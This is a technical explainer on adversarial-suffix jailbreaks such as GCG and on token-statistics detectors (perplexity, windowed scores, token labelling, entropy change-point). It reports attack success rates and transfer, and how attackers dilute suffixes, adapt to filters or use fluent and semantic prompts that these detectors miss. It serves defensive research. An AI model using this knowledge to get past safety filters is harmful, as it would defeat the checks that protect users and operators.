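# Detecting adversarial-suffix jailbreaks from token statistics, compared with training models to refuse

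## Adversarial suffixes, refusal and the two places to defend

An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a language model carry out what it would otherwise refuse. The technique became widely known in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its suffixes looked like gibberish, and within about two months other researchers had proposed flagging any prompt whose text is too improbable, a check that takes little compute. The main alternative, which developers can combine with this check, is to train the model to keep refusing the request no matter what text follows it.

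### Tokens, probabilities and refusal

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the single steps:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

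The model generates text by picking a next token from this distribution, appending it and repeating. Running the model over existing text also gives the probability of each token in that text. Filters based on token statistics use these probabilities, most often to compute perplexity, a score that rises as the text gets less probable.

Developers start from a model trained on web text, including objectionable text, and fine-tune it, usually on human judgements of good and bad answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls one result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. A refusal is still a sequence of tokens, and fine-tuning makes an apology the likely opening after a harmful request and "Sure, here is" an unlikely but possible one. An attacker who can change the text before the answer can make "Sure, here is" more likely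 again.

Refusal also corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at a given layer). This "refusal direction" is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

### Why the 2023 suffixes were gibberish

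GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that begins that way tends to continue. The search starts from arbitrary filler and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's own gradients to estimate which swaps will help and keeping the best one it tries. On the open model Vicuna-7B, Zou and colleagues obtained the harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests with a separate suffix for each. A single suffix that they optimised over 25 requests at once worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

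That objective doesn't reward readability, so the best token for a given position may be a scrap of code, half a foreign word or a bracket, if it makes the opening more likely. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that attackers on language models had no reason to care about readability. Attacks on image classifiers traditionally had to look innocent to a person, but nobody checks prompts that way. The gibberish was a by-product of the search, and the attack is not known to need it. Zou and colleagues noticed that a few fragments read like garbled instructions about how to start the answer.

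### Why some suffixes worked on models nobody had optimised against

GCG needs gradients and therefore the model's weights, which companies keep private for closed models. But suffixes optimised on open models also worked on several closed ones. When Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates rose to 86.6% and 46.9%. The rate for Claude 2 was only 2.1%. The best individually optimised suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5, so much of the 86.6% comes from trying several suffixes per request.

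Zou and colleagues suggest that the unevenness arises because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer best between a model and its copy. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied activations inside the models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts on four small open models, then tested every suffix on the other prompts. On all four models, suffixes that pushed the activations further from the refusal direction transferred more often, while similarity in meaning between two prompts barely predicted transfer. Rewarding that push during the suffix search on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, which supports the explanation, though the effect was small. Most of these results concern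 transfer between prompts on one model. Between models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen far more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2.

Longer optimisation can also weaken an attack. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success against closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell. *AnchorRep* (2026) similarly reports that suffixes that scored badly on GCG's own objective transferred better between prompts, perhaps because the better-scoring ones had overfitted to a single prompt.

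Transfer to large closed models has since become much less reliable. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that GCG strings that worked on a small Qwen model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These attacks were prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads for someone else, so they are only loosely comparable to the 2023 results.

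### The two places to defend

Mazeika and colleagues divide defences into system-level defences, which add protections around the model without changing it, and model-level defences, which alter the model itself. A token-statistics filter is a system-level defence. It scores the prompt before the model answers, and if the score crosses a threshold, the system blocks the prompt or handles it differently. Refusal training is a model-level defence because it changes the model's weights.

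The filter flags unusual token sequences regardless of harm, so it would flag a request for a cake recipe with a gibberish suffix but pass a plainly worded request for a weapon. Jain and colleagues intended this. They set their threshold so that every harmful request in their test set would pass if sent without a suffix, leaving the model to refuse it. A filter of this type can therefore only supplement refusal, and the useful comparison is between a model with some refusal training plus a filter and a model with better refusal training.

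A filter can run on a small, old model and needs no retraining. A business that rents a model and cannot change its weights can still add a filter, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it off. Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it stays with a downloaded model, though anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it away. It can also, in principle, cover attacks that contain no odd tokens. Both defences can reject harmless requests. The filter may block a prompt because it looks strange, and the trained model may over-refuse, declining a request because it resembles a harmful one.

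### Gibberish suffixes, fluent suffixes and semantic jailbreaks

GCG produces a gibberish suffix when its search optimizes only for the model's answer. Fluent suffixes come from searches that also reward ordinary-looking text. A semantic jailbreak works through its meaning, for example by setting up a role-play, a hypothetical or an invented persona with special permissions. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines a semantic jailbreak as a prompt that has perplexity in the range of ordinary text and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would make the attack fail.

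A filter's results on one kind of attack are weak evidence of how it will do on another. The filters were designed to catch gibberish, so they should at least succeed there. A semantic jailbreak has no unusual token statistics to detect, and Alon and Kamfonas (2023) reported in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* that jailbreaks written by people scored like regular text. Missing these is a limit of the method, not a defect in a particular filter. The main dispute is over how much less effective an attack becomes when the search must also make the suffix fluent enough to look normal.

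Researchers do not all classify attacks in the same way. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with GCG as a "token-level" attack that produces statistically unusual strings, but Hofer and colleagues describe the output of TAP, an extension of PAIR, as coherent and interpretable. A detection rate for "token-level attacks" can therefore average over strings that differ greatly in readability.

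### Test sets and measures

Two collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 text only and 110 with an image. A hundred of the text behaviours come with a passage of context, which makes them longer and closer to real use. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 of the 510 behaviours for testing and forbid developers to tune attacks or defences on them. Attack methods build their prompts from the requests in these collections. Neither collection is a sample of benign traffic, so neither can be used to measure how often a filter flags harmless prompts.

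The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate. For a behaviour $y$, a model $f$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, HarmBench defines it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The details matter more than they look. Mazeika and colleagues found that under an older scoring method, which searches the answer for set phrases, the choice of $T$ alone could shift the rate by up to 30%. They concluded that figures from different papers were effectively incomparable, and fixed $T$ at 512.

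Detectors have their own measures, all calculated from one table. In an invented example, 10,000 prompts reach a filter and 100 of them are attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is 90/100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is 495/9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks: 90/585, about 15%. Six out of seven alarms are false, although both rates looked respectable. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 0.26 here. Alon and Kamfonas, whose own data contained under 1% attacks, prefer a variant that gives recall more weight:

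$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

Precision and F1 depend on the mix of prompts. With 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, the same filter's precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 0.92. A high F1 on a balanced test set therefore doesn't predict a high F1 in a service where attacks are rare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at low false-positive rates. If 5% of benign prompts, perhaps code snippets, score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 5% catches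 no attacks.

Papers also differ in what they count as an attack. Alon and Kamfonas label prompts by intention, whether or not the string would have worked. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor on conversations that were all attacks, and counted an alarm as false if the attack failed. The share of attacks that a filter misses is also not an attack success rate, because the model may still refuse them. If a filter misses 20% of attacks and the model complies with half of those, the success rate is 10%.

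### What the attacker knows and whether the attacker adapts

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's access and knowledge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker with scores sends prompts and gets back the probabilities of the output tokens. The most restricted attacker sends prompts and gets back only the text. If there is a filter, the attacker's access to it and knowledge of it are separate questions, since an attacker may have the model's weights but not know that a filter exists. Jain and colleagues use "gray-box" for the case where key parts of the defence stay secret.

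A fixed attack set is a list of prompts made in advance, usually against an undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and redesigns the attack around it. Nasr and colleagues do not count rerunning standard GCG on a defended model as adaptive, because the search ignores the defence. They attacked 12 published defences adaptively and exceeded 90% success on most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

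Researchers disagree about how much computing power to allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues cap it at the budget of the original GCG work, 513,000 model evaluations, and argue that a defence has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues set no such cap, because they consider a defence insecure if a day of computation on a GPU cluster can break it. Both positions are reasonable, but the first concerns discouraging ordinary misuse and the second concerns withstanding a determined attacker.

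### What each kind of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but no others. For instance, a guarantee for suffixes up to a certain length gives no protection against a role-play prompt with no suffix to remove.

Tests on a fixed attack set show whether a filter catches the strings it was built for, and allow a fair comparison between two filters on the same strings. They cannot show whether a filter still works once attackers adapt to it. Measurements on benign prompts give the false-positive rate but do not measure security. They are the only evidence on whether a service could use the filter without blocking too many legitimate prompts, provided the test prompts resemble what its users type.

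A successful adaptive attack proves that an attacker with the same access and budget can beat the defence, but a failed one shows only that that attempt did not work, and the next search method may do better. Operators care about what attackers actually send and what gets through. Records from deployed systems come closest to showing this, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed.

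## How each detector scores a prompt

Most token-statistics detectors start from the probabilities of the prompt's tokens but differ in how they combine those probabilities into a score. The choice of method matters a great deal because a suffix is usually short and follows a longer, ordinary request.

### Whole-prompt perplexity

The building block is a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the tokens before it:

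$$s_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, one with 3% has about 3.5, and one with 0.03% has about 8. The perplexity of a prompt of $n$ tokens is the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as random draws from 100 equally likely tokens. Some papers report perplexity and others report its logarithm, the average surprisal. Both rank prompts in the same order, so a filter works equally well with either.

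Jain and colleagues let a prompt pass if its log-perplexity is below a threshold $T$. (The first formula in their paper omits the division by $n$, but the filter includes it, which keeps long prompts from scoring high merely because of their length.) They set $T$ to the highest value among the plain AdvBench requests so that all of those requests pass, which requires no examples of attacks. Alon and Kamfonas instead pick the threshold that gives the best $F_2$ score on a labelled mixture of attacks and regular prompts. An operator could also decide what share of harmless prompts it is willing to flag and use benign traffic to set the threshold accordingly.

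Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. Jain and colleagues score each prompt with the model they are protecting and call the result a self-perplexity filter. Alon and Kamfonas use GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. A threshold tuned on one scoring model is of little use with another, because the models assign different probabilities and may also split the same text into different tokens.

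Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it makes sense. GCG starts its search from a filler suffix of 20 exclamation marks, and Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts still carrying this filler had perplexities below 18. A row of exclamation marks is meaningless, but after the first few, the next one is easy to predict. Conversely, even an ordinary first token has high surprisal because it has no context, and in a two-word prompt it makes up half the average.

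The operator must also decide which text to score. For prompt injections, Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that scores only the part an attacker could have written, such as a retrieved email. As written, the report's rule is to refuse when the log-likelihood is above a threshold. That would block the most ordinary emails, so the intended quantity must be the negative log-likelihood.

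### Windowed perplexity

An average over the whole prompt dilutes the suffix. Suppose a request has 60 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3.5 nats, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 8 nats. Then

$$\frac{60 \times 3.5 + 20 \times 8}{80} = 4.625, \qquad e^{4.625} \approx 102$$

The request alone would have a perplexity of 33 and the suffix alone about 2,980. Together they have a perplexity of 102, which is much closer to the request's, and plenty of harmless prompts score that high. With 180 ordinary tokens in front of the same suffix, the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to 52, so an attacker can lower the score by writing a longer request.

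Windowed perplexity avoids this by averaging over short stretches of $w$ tokens and keeping the highest result:

$$\mathrm{WPPL}(x) = \max_{j}\ \exp\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1} s_i\right)$$

In the example, a 10-token window that lies inside the suffix scores about 2,980, however much ordinary text comes before it.

The windows may or may not overlap. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into contiguous chunks of 10 tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, also use non-overlapping windows, of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, as a baseline. Non-overlapping windows are simple, but a short suffix can straddle a boundary. If a 10-token suffix is split evenly between two windows, each window averages 5.75 nats and the score drops from 2,980 to 314. A suffix of 19 tokens or more always fills at least one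 10-token window. Sliding the window one token at a time removes the problem for shorter suffixes too, and it adds almost no computation because the surprisals have already been calculated.

Taking the maximum makes false positives more likely, because an ordinary prompt of 80 tokens now has eight chances to score high, and a single run of surnames, digits or code may be enough. The threshold for windows therefore has to be higher than the one for whole prompts, and Jain and colleagues set it separately, at the highest value of any window in the AdvBench requests. The window length is a compromise. A one-token window scores the prompt by its least probable token alone, which may just be a rare name, while a window much longer than the suffix again dilutes the suffix's score with the ordinary text around it.

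### Perplexity and length together

Alon and Kamfonas keep the perplexity of the whole prompt but add its length in tokens as a second feature. Many of the regular prompts they found with very high perplexity were single words or short phrases, often containing non-English words, misspellings, mathematics or code. A prompt with an adversarial suffix is never that short, because it contains a complete request followed by a long string. If a two-word Turkish query and an 80-token prompt with a suffix both had a perplexity of 3,000, a threshold on perplexity alone would treat them alike, but a rule that also uses length could pass the query and flag the other prompt.

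A high average is also better evidence of something odd when the prompt is long, because an average over 80 tokens varies much less from one prompt to the next than an average over two tokens.

Alon and Kamfonas fit the boundary between attacks and regular prompts with LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree splits the prompts by questions such as whether the perplexity and length exceed certain values, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of the trees' outputs is the prompt's score. Because attacks were rare in their data, they used half of them for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test, but split the regular prompts 70%, 15% and 15%. They then chose the cut-off that maximised $F_2$ on the validation prompts.

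The classifier depends more on its training examples than a plain perplexity filter does, because its trees are fitted to one particular collection of GCG prompts. It would need new training data to handle a different attack or longer benign prompts.

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails also combines length and perplexity, but it flags long prompts with low perplexity. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the toolkit computes perplexity with GPT-2 Large and applies two checks. The first divides the prompt's length by its perplexity, with an example threshold of 89.79. A prompt of length 4,000 with a perplexity of 40 scores 100 and triggers the check. This catches long, fluent prompts, such as elaborate role-play instructions, but appending gibberish lowers the score. The second check, which is more relevant to suffixes, computes the perplexity of the beginning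 and the end of the prompt separately, with an example threshold of 1,845.65. With the numbers in the dilution example, an end piece that lay wholly inside the suffix would exceed this threshold.

### Labelling individual tokens

A window score shows roughly where the odd text is, but the boundaries it gives depend on where the windows fall. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) label each token separately, with $c_i = 1$ if token $i$ belongs to an adversarial string and $c_i = 0$ otherwise.

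They treat the prompt as a mixture of text from two sources. Ordinary tokens follow the language model's probabilities, so the cost of calling a token ordinary is its surprisal $s_i$. For adversarial tokens they need some other distribution, and since the real output of a suffix search is too complicated to write down, they assume that it picks uniformly from the set $\Sigma$ of printable tokens. The cost of calling a token adversarial is then $\log|\Sigma|$, whatever the token is. The chosen labels are those that minimise

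$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i \log|\Sigma|\Big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The term with $\lambda$ adds a penalty each time the label changes from one token to the next. This penalty reflects the assumption that suffixes are unbroken runs of tokens, so a rare word in the middle of a normal sentence should not be labeled adversarial. The term with $\mu$ adjusts the penalty for labeling any token adversarial, and a negative value lowers it.

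With 50,000 printable tokens, $\log|\Sigma|$ is about 10.8. Hu and colleagues use $\mu = -1$ and $\lambda = 20$ by default, so labeling a token adversarial lowers its contribution to the objective only if its surprisal is above about 9.8 nats. The total reduction over a run of tokens labeled adversarial must also exceed the penalties for switching labels.

- A lone token of 14 nats in mid-sentence saves 4.2 but needs two label changes, which cost 40. It stays ordinary.
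- Twenty tokens of 11 nats at the end of a prompt save 24 in total and need only one change, which costs 20. They get the adversarial label. Fifteen such tokens would save just 18 and escape it.
- The suffix in the dilution example, at 8 nats per token, never gets the label however long it runs, because 8 is below 9.8.

The last case shows how demanding the uniform assumption is. At these settings, the detector flags a string only if it is nearly as improbable as tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, while a window filter could flag a much less improbable string. Changing $\mu$ moves the cut-off. When Hu and colleagues searched for the best settings for eight scoring models, $\mu$ ranged from −2.0 to 0.5 and $\lambda$ from about 6 to 20. They chose the settings whose labels overlapped best with the true suffixes, so the search needs examples where the suffix's position is known.

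When $\lambda$ is zero, the method reduces to classifying each token by its own surprisal. When $\lambda$ is infinite, all tokens must share one label, which depends only on their average surprisal, as in a whole-prompt filter.

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible labellings, but there is no need to try them all. Writing $a_t = \log|\Sigma| + \mu - s_t$ for the extra cost of labelling token $t$ adversarial, the algorithm works from left to right and keeps only two numbers, the lowest cost of any labelling so far that ends in 0 and the lowest that ends in 1:

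$$\delta_t(c) = \min_{c' \in \{0,1\}}\Big[\delta_{t-1}(c') + a_t c + \lambda|c - c'|\Big]$$

After the last token, the algorithm picks the ending with the lower total loss and traces its choices back to the start. Computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The first token has high surprisal because no context precedes it, so Hu and colleagues set its loss equal under both labels, which makes it take the second token's label.

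Hu and colleagues also give a version that outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. It gives each labelling a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$ and replaces the minimum in the recursion with a sum over labellings. This yields a probability for each token and a probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. For one well-known GCG suffix, the second probability was about $10^{-27}$. They call this figure a p-value, but it is a posterior probability that depends on $\lambda$, $\mu$ and the assumption of uniform picks, so it shouldn't be taken as the real chance of a false alarm.

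### N-gram perplexity

All the methods so far need a neural language model to supply the probabilities. An n-gram model gets them by counting. It goes through a large body of text, records how often each run of $n$ tokens occurs, and estimates the probability of a token from the few tokens just before it. With pairs of tokens ($n = 2$) the estimate is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) \approx \frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1}, x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})}$$

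If "of" occurs a million times in the text and "the" follows it 250,000 times, then "the" has a probability of 25% after "of", and a surprisal of 1.4 nats. If a closing bracket follows "of" only twice, its surprisal there is 13 nats. Many pairs never occur and would get a probability of zero, so in practice such models add a small amount to every count. The same formula as before then gives the perplexity of the whole prompt or of each window.

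*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a model of this kind by Boreiko and colleagues (2025) as a lookup table that scores how fluent a text is. Boreiko and colleagues also use it as a common measure for comparing attacks. With a table, anyone can check why a prompt scored high by looking up its rare combinations and their counts. The score is also the same whichever chat model receives the prompt.

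The disadvantage of a pair model is that it uses only the previous token as context, so a string in which every neighbouring pair is common scores as fluent even if the whole is nonsense. A neural model, which uses all the preceding text, gives many such strings a lower probability. Longer n-grams reduce the problem, but the number of possible combinations multiplies with each added token, and soon most of those in any new prompt are missing from the table.

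### Characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low. It doesn't use probabilities.

Measuring characters per token works because of how most tokenisers build their vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a training corpus, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens because their pieces often occur together. Strings that are rare in the corpus go through fewer merges, so the tokeniser splits them into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a 613-character English passage that takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage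 still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. Their threshold is 2.92 for that tokeniser and between 2.69 and 2.81 for the three others they use, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models.

An enciphered instruction inside a normal message causes the same dilution problem as a suffix, and the remedy is again a sliding window, which is five tokens wide in the paper's example.

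Chinese and Arabic need separate treatment, because ordinary text in these scripts also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokeniser, which has few tokens for such scripts and often splits one written character into several tokens. A Chinese greeting of three characters takes six GPT-2 tokens, each of which decodes on its own to at least one junk character. The decoded pieces are therefore longer in total than the original text, whereas for text in Latin letters the two lengths are equal. The filter uses the ratio of these lengths to identify prompts in other scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan leave out enciphered Chinese or Arabic, for lack of evidence that such attacks work.

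The method was designed for ciphers and encodings such as Base64, reversed text and "leetspeak" (which swaps letters for similar-looking digits), and it's doubtful how well it works on adversarial suffixes. A cipher changes the text before it is tokenised, whereas GCG picks tokens directly from the vocabulary and can choose long ones as easily as short ones. The GCG suffix that Alon and Kamfonas print has odd punctuation but also whole words such as "write" and "please". A string like that can be very improbable as a sequence and still have a normal number of characters per token.

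### The entropy change-point detector

The detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues is meant for fluent suffixes, whose tokens are each fairly probable. It uses next-token entropy, which measures how widely the model's prediction spreads over the vocabulary $V$ at position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

If four tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.4 nats. If one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero. Entropy at a position depends only on the text before it, whereas surprisal also depends on which token then appears. After "The capital of France is", the entropy is low even if the next word turns out to be "bracket", which has a high surprisal.

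Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect fluent suffixes to raise entropy because the attacker's search must keep the text readable. The search can only choose among plausible tokens, so it has more options at high-entropy positions, where many tokens are plausible. A successful fluent suffix should therefore run through such positions for longer than ordinary text does. This is an intuition about the search, not a derivation. Based on it, the detector looks for a lasting rise in entropy partway through the prompt.

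**The baseline.** Typical entropy differs from model to model, so the detector needs a reference. It takes one from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every conversation. From the entropies $H_1^{\text{sys}}, \dots, H_m^{\text{sys}}$ at its $m$ tokens, the detector computes a centre and a spread:

$$\hat\mu_0 = \text{median}(H^{\text{sys}}), \qquad \hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|H_i^{\text{sys}} - \hat\mu_0|$$

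The second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A small minimum value keeps $\hat\sigma_0$ from being zero.

Medians stop a few extreme tokens from distorting the reference. In a toy system prompt with entropies of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 6.0, the median is 2.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 3.5, and their median is 0.5, so $\hat\sigma_0$ is 0.74. The single value of 6.0 would raise the ordinary mean to 2.9 and the standard deviation to 1.9.

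**Standardisation.** The detector then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as a distance from the baseline:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{usr}} - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

With the toy baseline, an entropy of 3.4 gives $Z = 1.2$. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give a $Z$ below 0.3, which would make the rise hard to notice.

**Accumulation.** One high value proves little, since ordinary text has uncertain moments too. The detector adds the values up with a cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

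$$W_t = \max\{0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Values above the baseline raise $W$ and values below it lower $W$, but never below zero. The slack $k$ is subtracted at every token so that small rises don't build up. The alarm goes off at the first token $\tau$ where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. To rank prompts without choosing a threshold, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the highest value of $W$ in the message.

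**The onset estimate.** When the alarm comes, the detector looks back for the last token at which $W$ was zero and takes the token after it as the start of the suffix:

$$\hat\nu = 1 + \max\{t < \tau : W_t = 0\}$$

If $W$ has never been zero since the message began, the estimate is token 1.

Six standardised values are enough to follow the whole procedure, with $k = 0$ and $h = 3$:

| Token | $Z_t$ | $W_{t-1} + Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
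|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

$W$ passes 3 at token 6, which triggers the alarm. It was last zero at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3. No single value came near 3, so applying the same threshold to each token separately would not have triggered an alarm. The estimate is one token early because the clear rise begins at token 4, but the harmless value before it, 0.1, happened to be positive. With a slack of 0.5, $W$ would stay at zero through token 3 and reach only 2.1 after token 6. The onset estimate would then be right, but the alarm would require more tokens.

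Real thresholds are much higher. On a conference poster, Alshaalan and Rodrigues show traces for Llama-2-7B with $k = 0$ and $h = 43.9$. At those settings, a suffix whose entropy stayed 1.5 units above the baseline would set off the alarm after about 30 tokens. A benign message that stayed only 0.2 units above the baseline would also set it off, after about 220 tokens. The detector therefore relies heavily on the assumption that users' messages have about the same entropy as the system prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that this holds for both normal and harmful requests without a suffix, but warn that the detector may need recalibrating if the benign traffic changes.

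When the slack is zero, longer messages are more likely to reach a high $W$ by chance. A positive slack counteracts this. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also try a slack of −0.5, which falls outside the classical rule. This negative slack adds half a unit per token, so the score partly measures length.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the method as training-free. No network is trained, but they use labelled examples to choose the threshold $h$ with the best F1. The optimality results proved for CUSUM don't carry over to this method, because they assume independent observations and likelihood ratios. The entropies of successive tokens aren't independent, and they aren't likelihood ratios. The accumulation step can also use statistics other than entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues run the same rule on surprisal as a comparison, but use entropy in the main detector because the system prompt gives it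 a natural baseline.

### Model access and computation

A perplexity filter can take its probabilities from the protected model or from a separate one. The protected model has to process the prompt anyway, so getting its probabilities takes almost no extra computation, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that a well-implemented filter might add none. But this only works for someone who runs the model or whose provider exposes the probabilities of prompt tokens. Many customers of closed models receive only the generated text. They can run a small open model alongside, but each prompt is then processed twice. The method of Hu and colleagues works with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, takes less than a gigabyte of memory and runs without a GPU.

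The entropy detector needs the model's whole probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position, whereas surprisal needs only the probability of the token that appears there. Alshaalan and Rodrigues list closed interfaces as a limitation. They suggest estimating the uncertainty from repeated samples but leave this as an open problem.

| Detector | Information it uses | Computation per prompt | Data for setting it up |
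|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-prompt perplexity | Probability of each prompt token | One model pass and an average | Plain requests without suffixes |
| Windowed perplexity | Probability of each prompt token | One model pass and an average per window | Plain requests without suffixes |
| Perplexity and length | Probability of each prompt token, token count | One GPT-2 pass and a set of small decision trees | Labelled attacks and regular prompts |
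| Token labelling | Probability of each prompt token | One GPT-2 pass, then a few operations per token | Suffixes with known positions, to choose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ |
| N-gram perplexity | The tokens and a table of counts | Table lookups, no neural model | A large body of text |
| Characters per token | The tokens alone | One division, or one per window | Plain and encoded prompts |
| Entropy change-point | Full next-token distribution at each position | The protected model's own pass, one entropy and one CUSUM update per token | The system prompt, labelled attacks and benign prompts |

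## What can be proved about detecting suffixes

The definition of perplexity implies a limit on how many suffixes can pass a perplexity filter. Stronger guarantees exist for Erase-and-Check and SmoothLLM, two defences that don't use token probabilities. Each guarantee depends on a condition about the attack, and attackers can violate some of these conditions much more easily than others.

### How many suffixes a perplexity filter lets through

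Take a suffix $x$ of $n$ tokens and compute its own perplexity, given the request in front of it. Perplexity is the suffix's probability raised to the power $-1/n$, so a ceiling on perplexity is a floor on probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = p(x)^{-1/n} \le T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(x) \ge T^{-n}$$

The probabilities of all possible $n$-token continuations add up to 1. If more than $T^n$ of them had a probability of at least $T^{-n}$, the total would exceed 1. So at most $T^n$ suffixes can pass.

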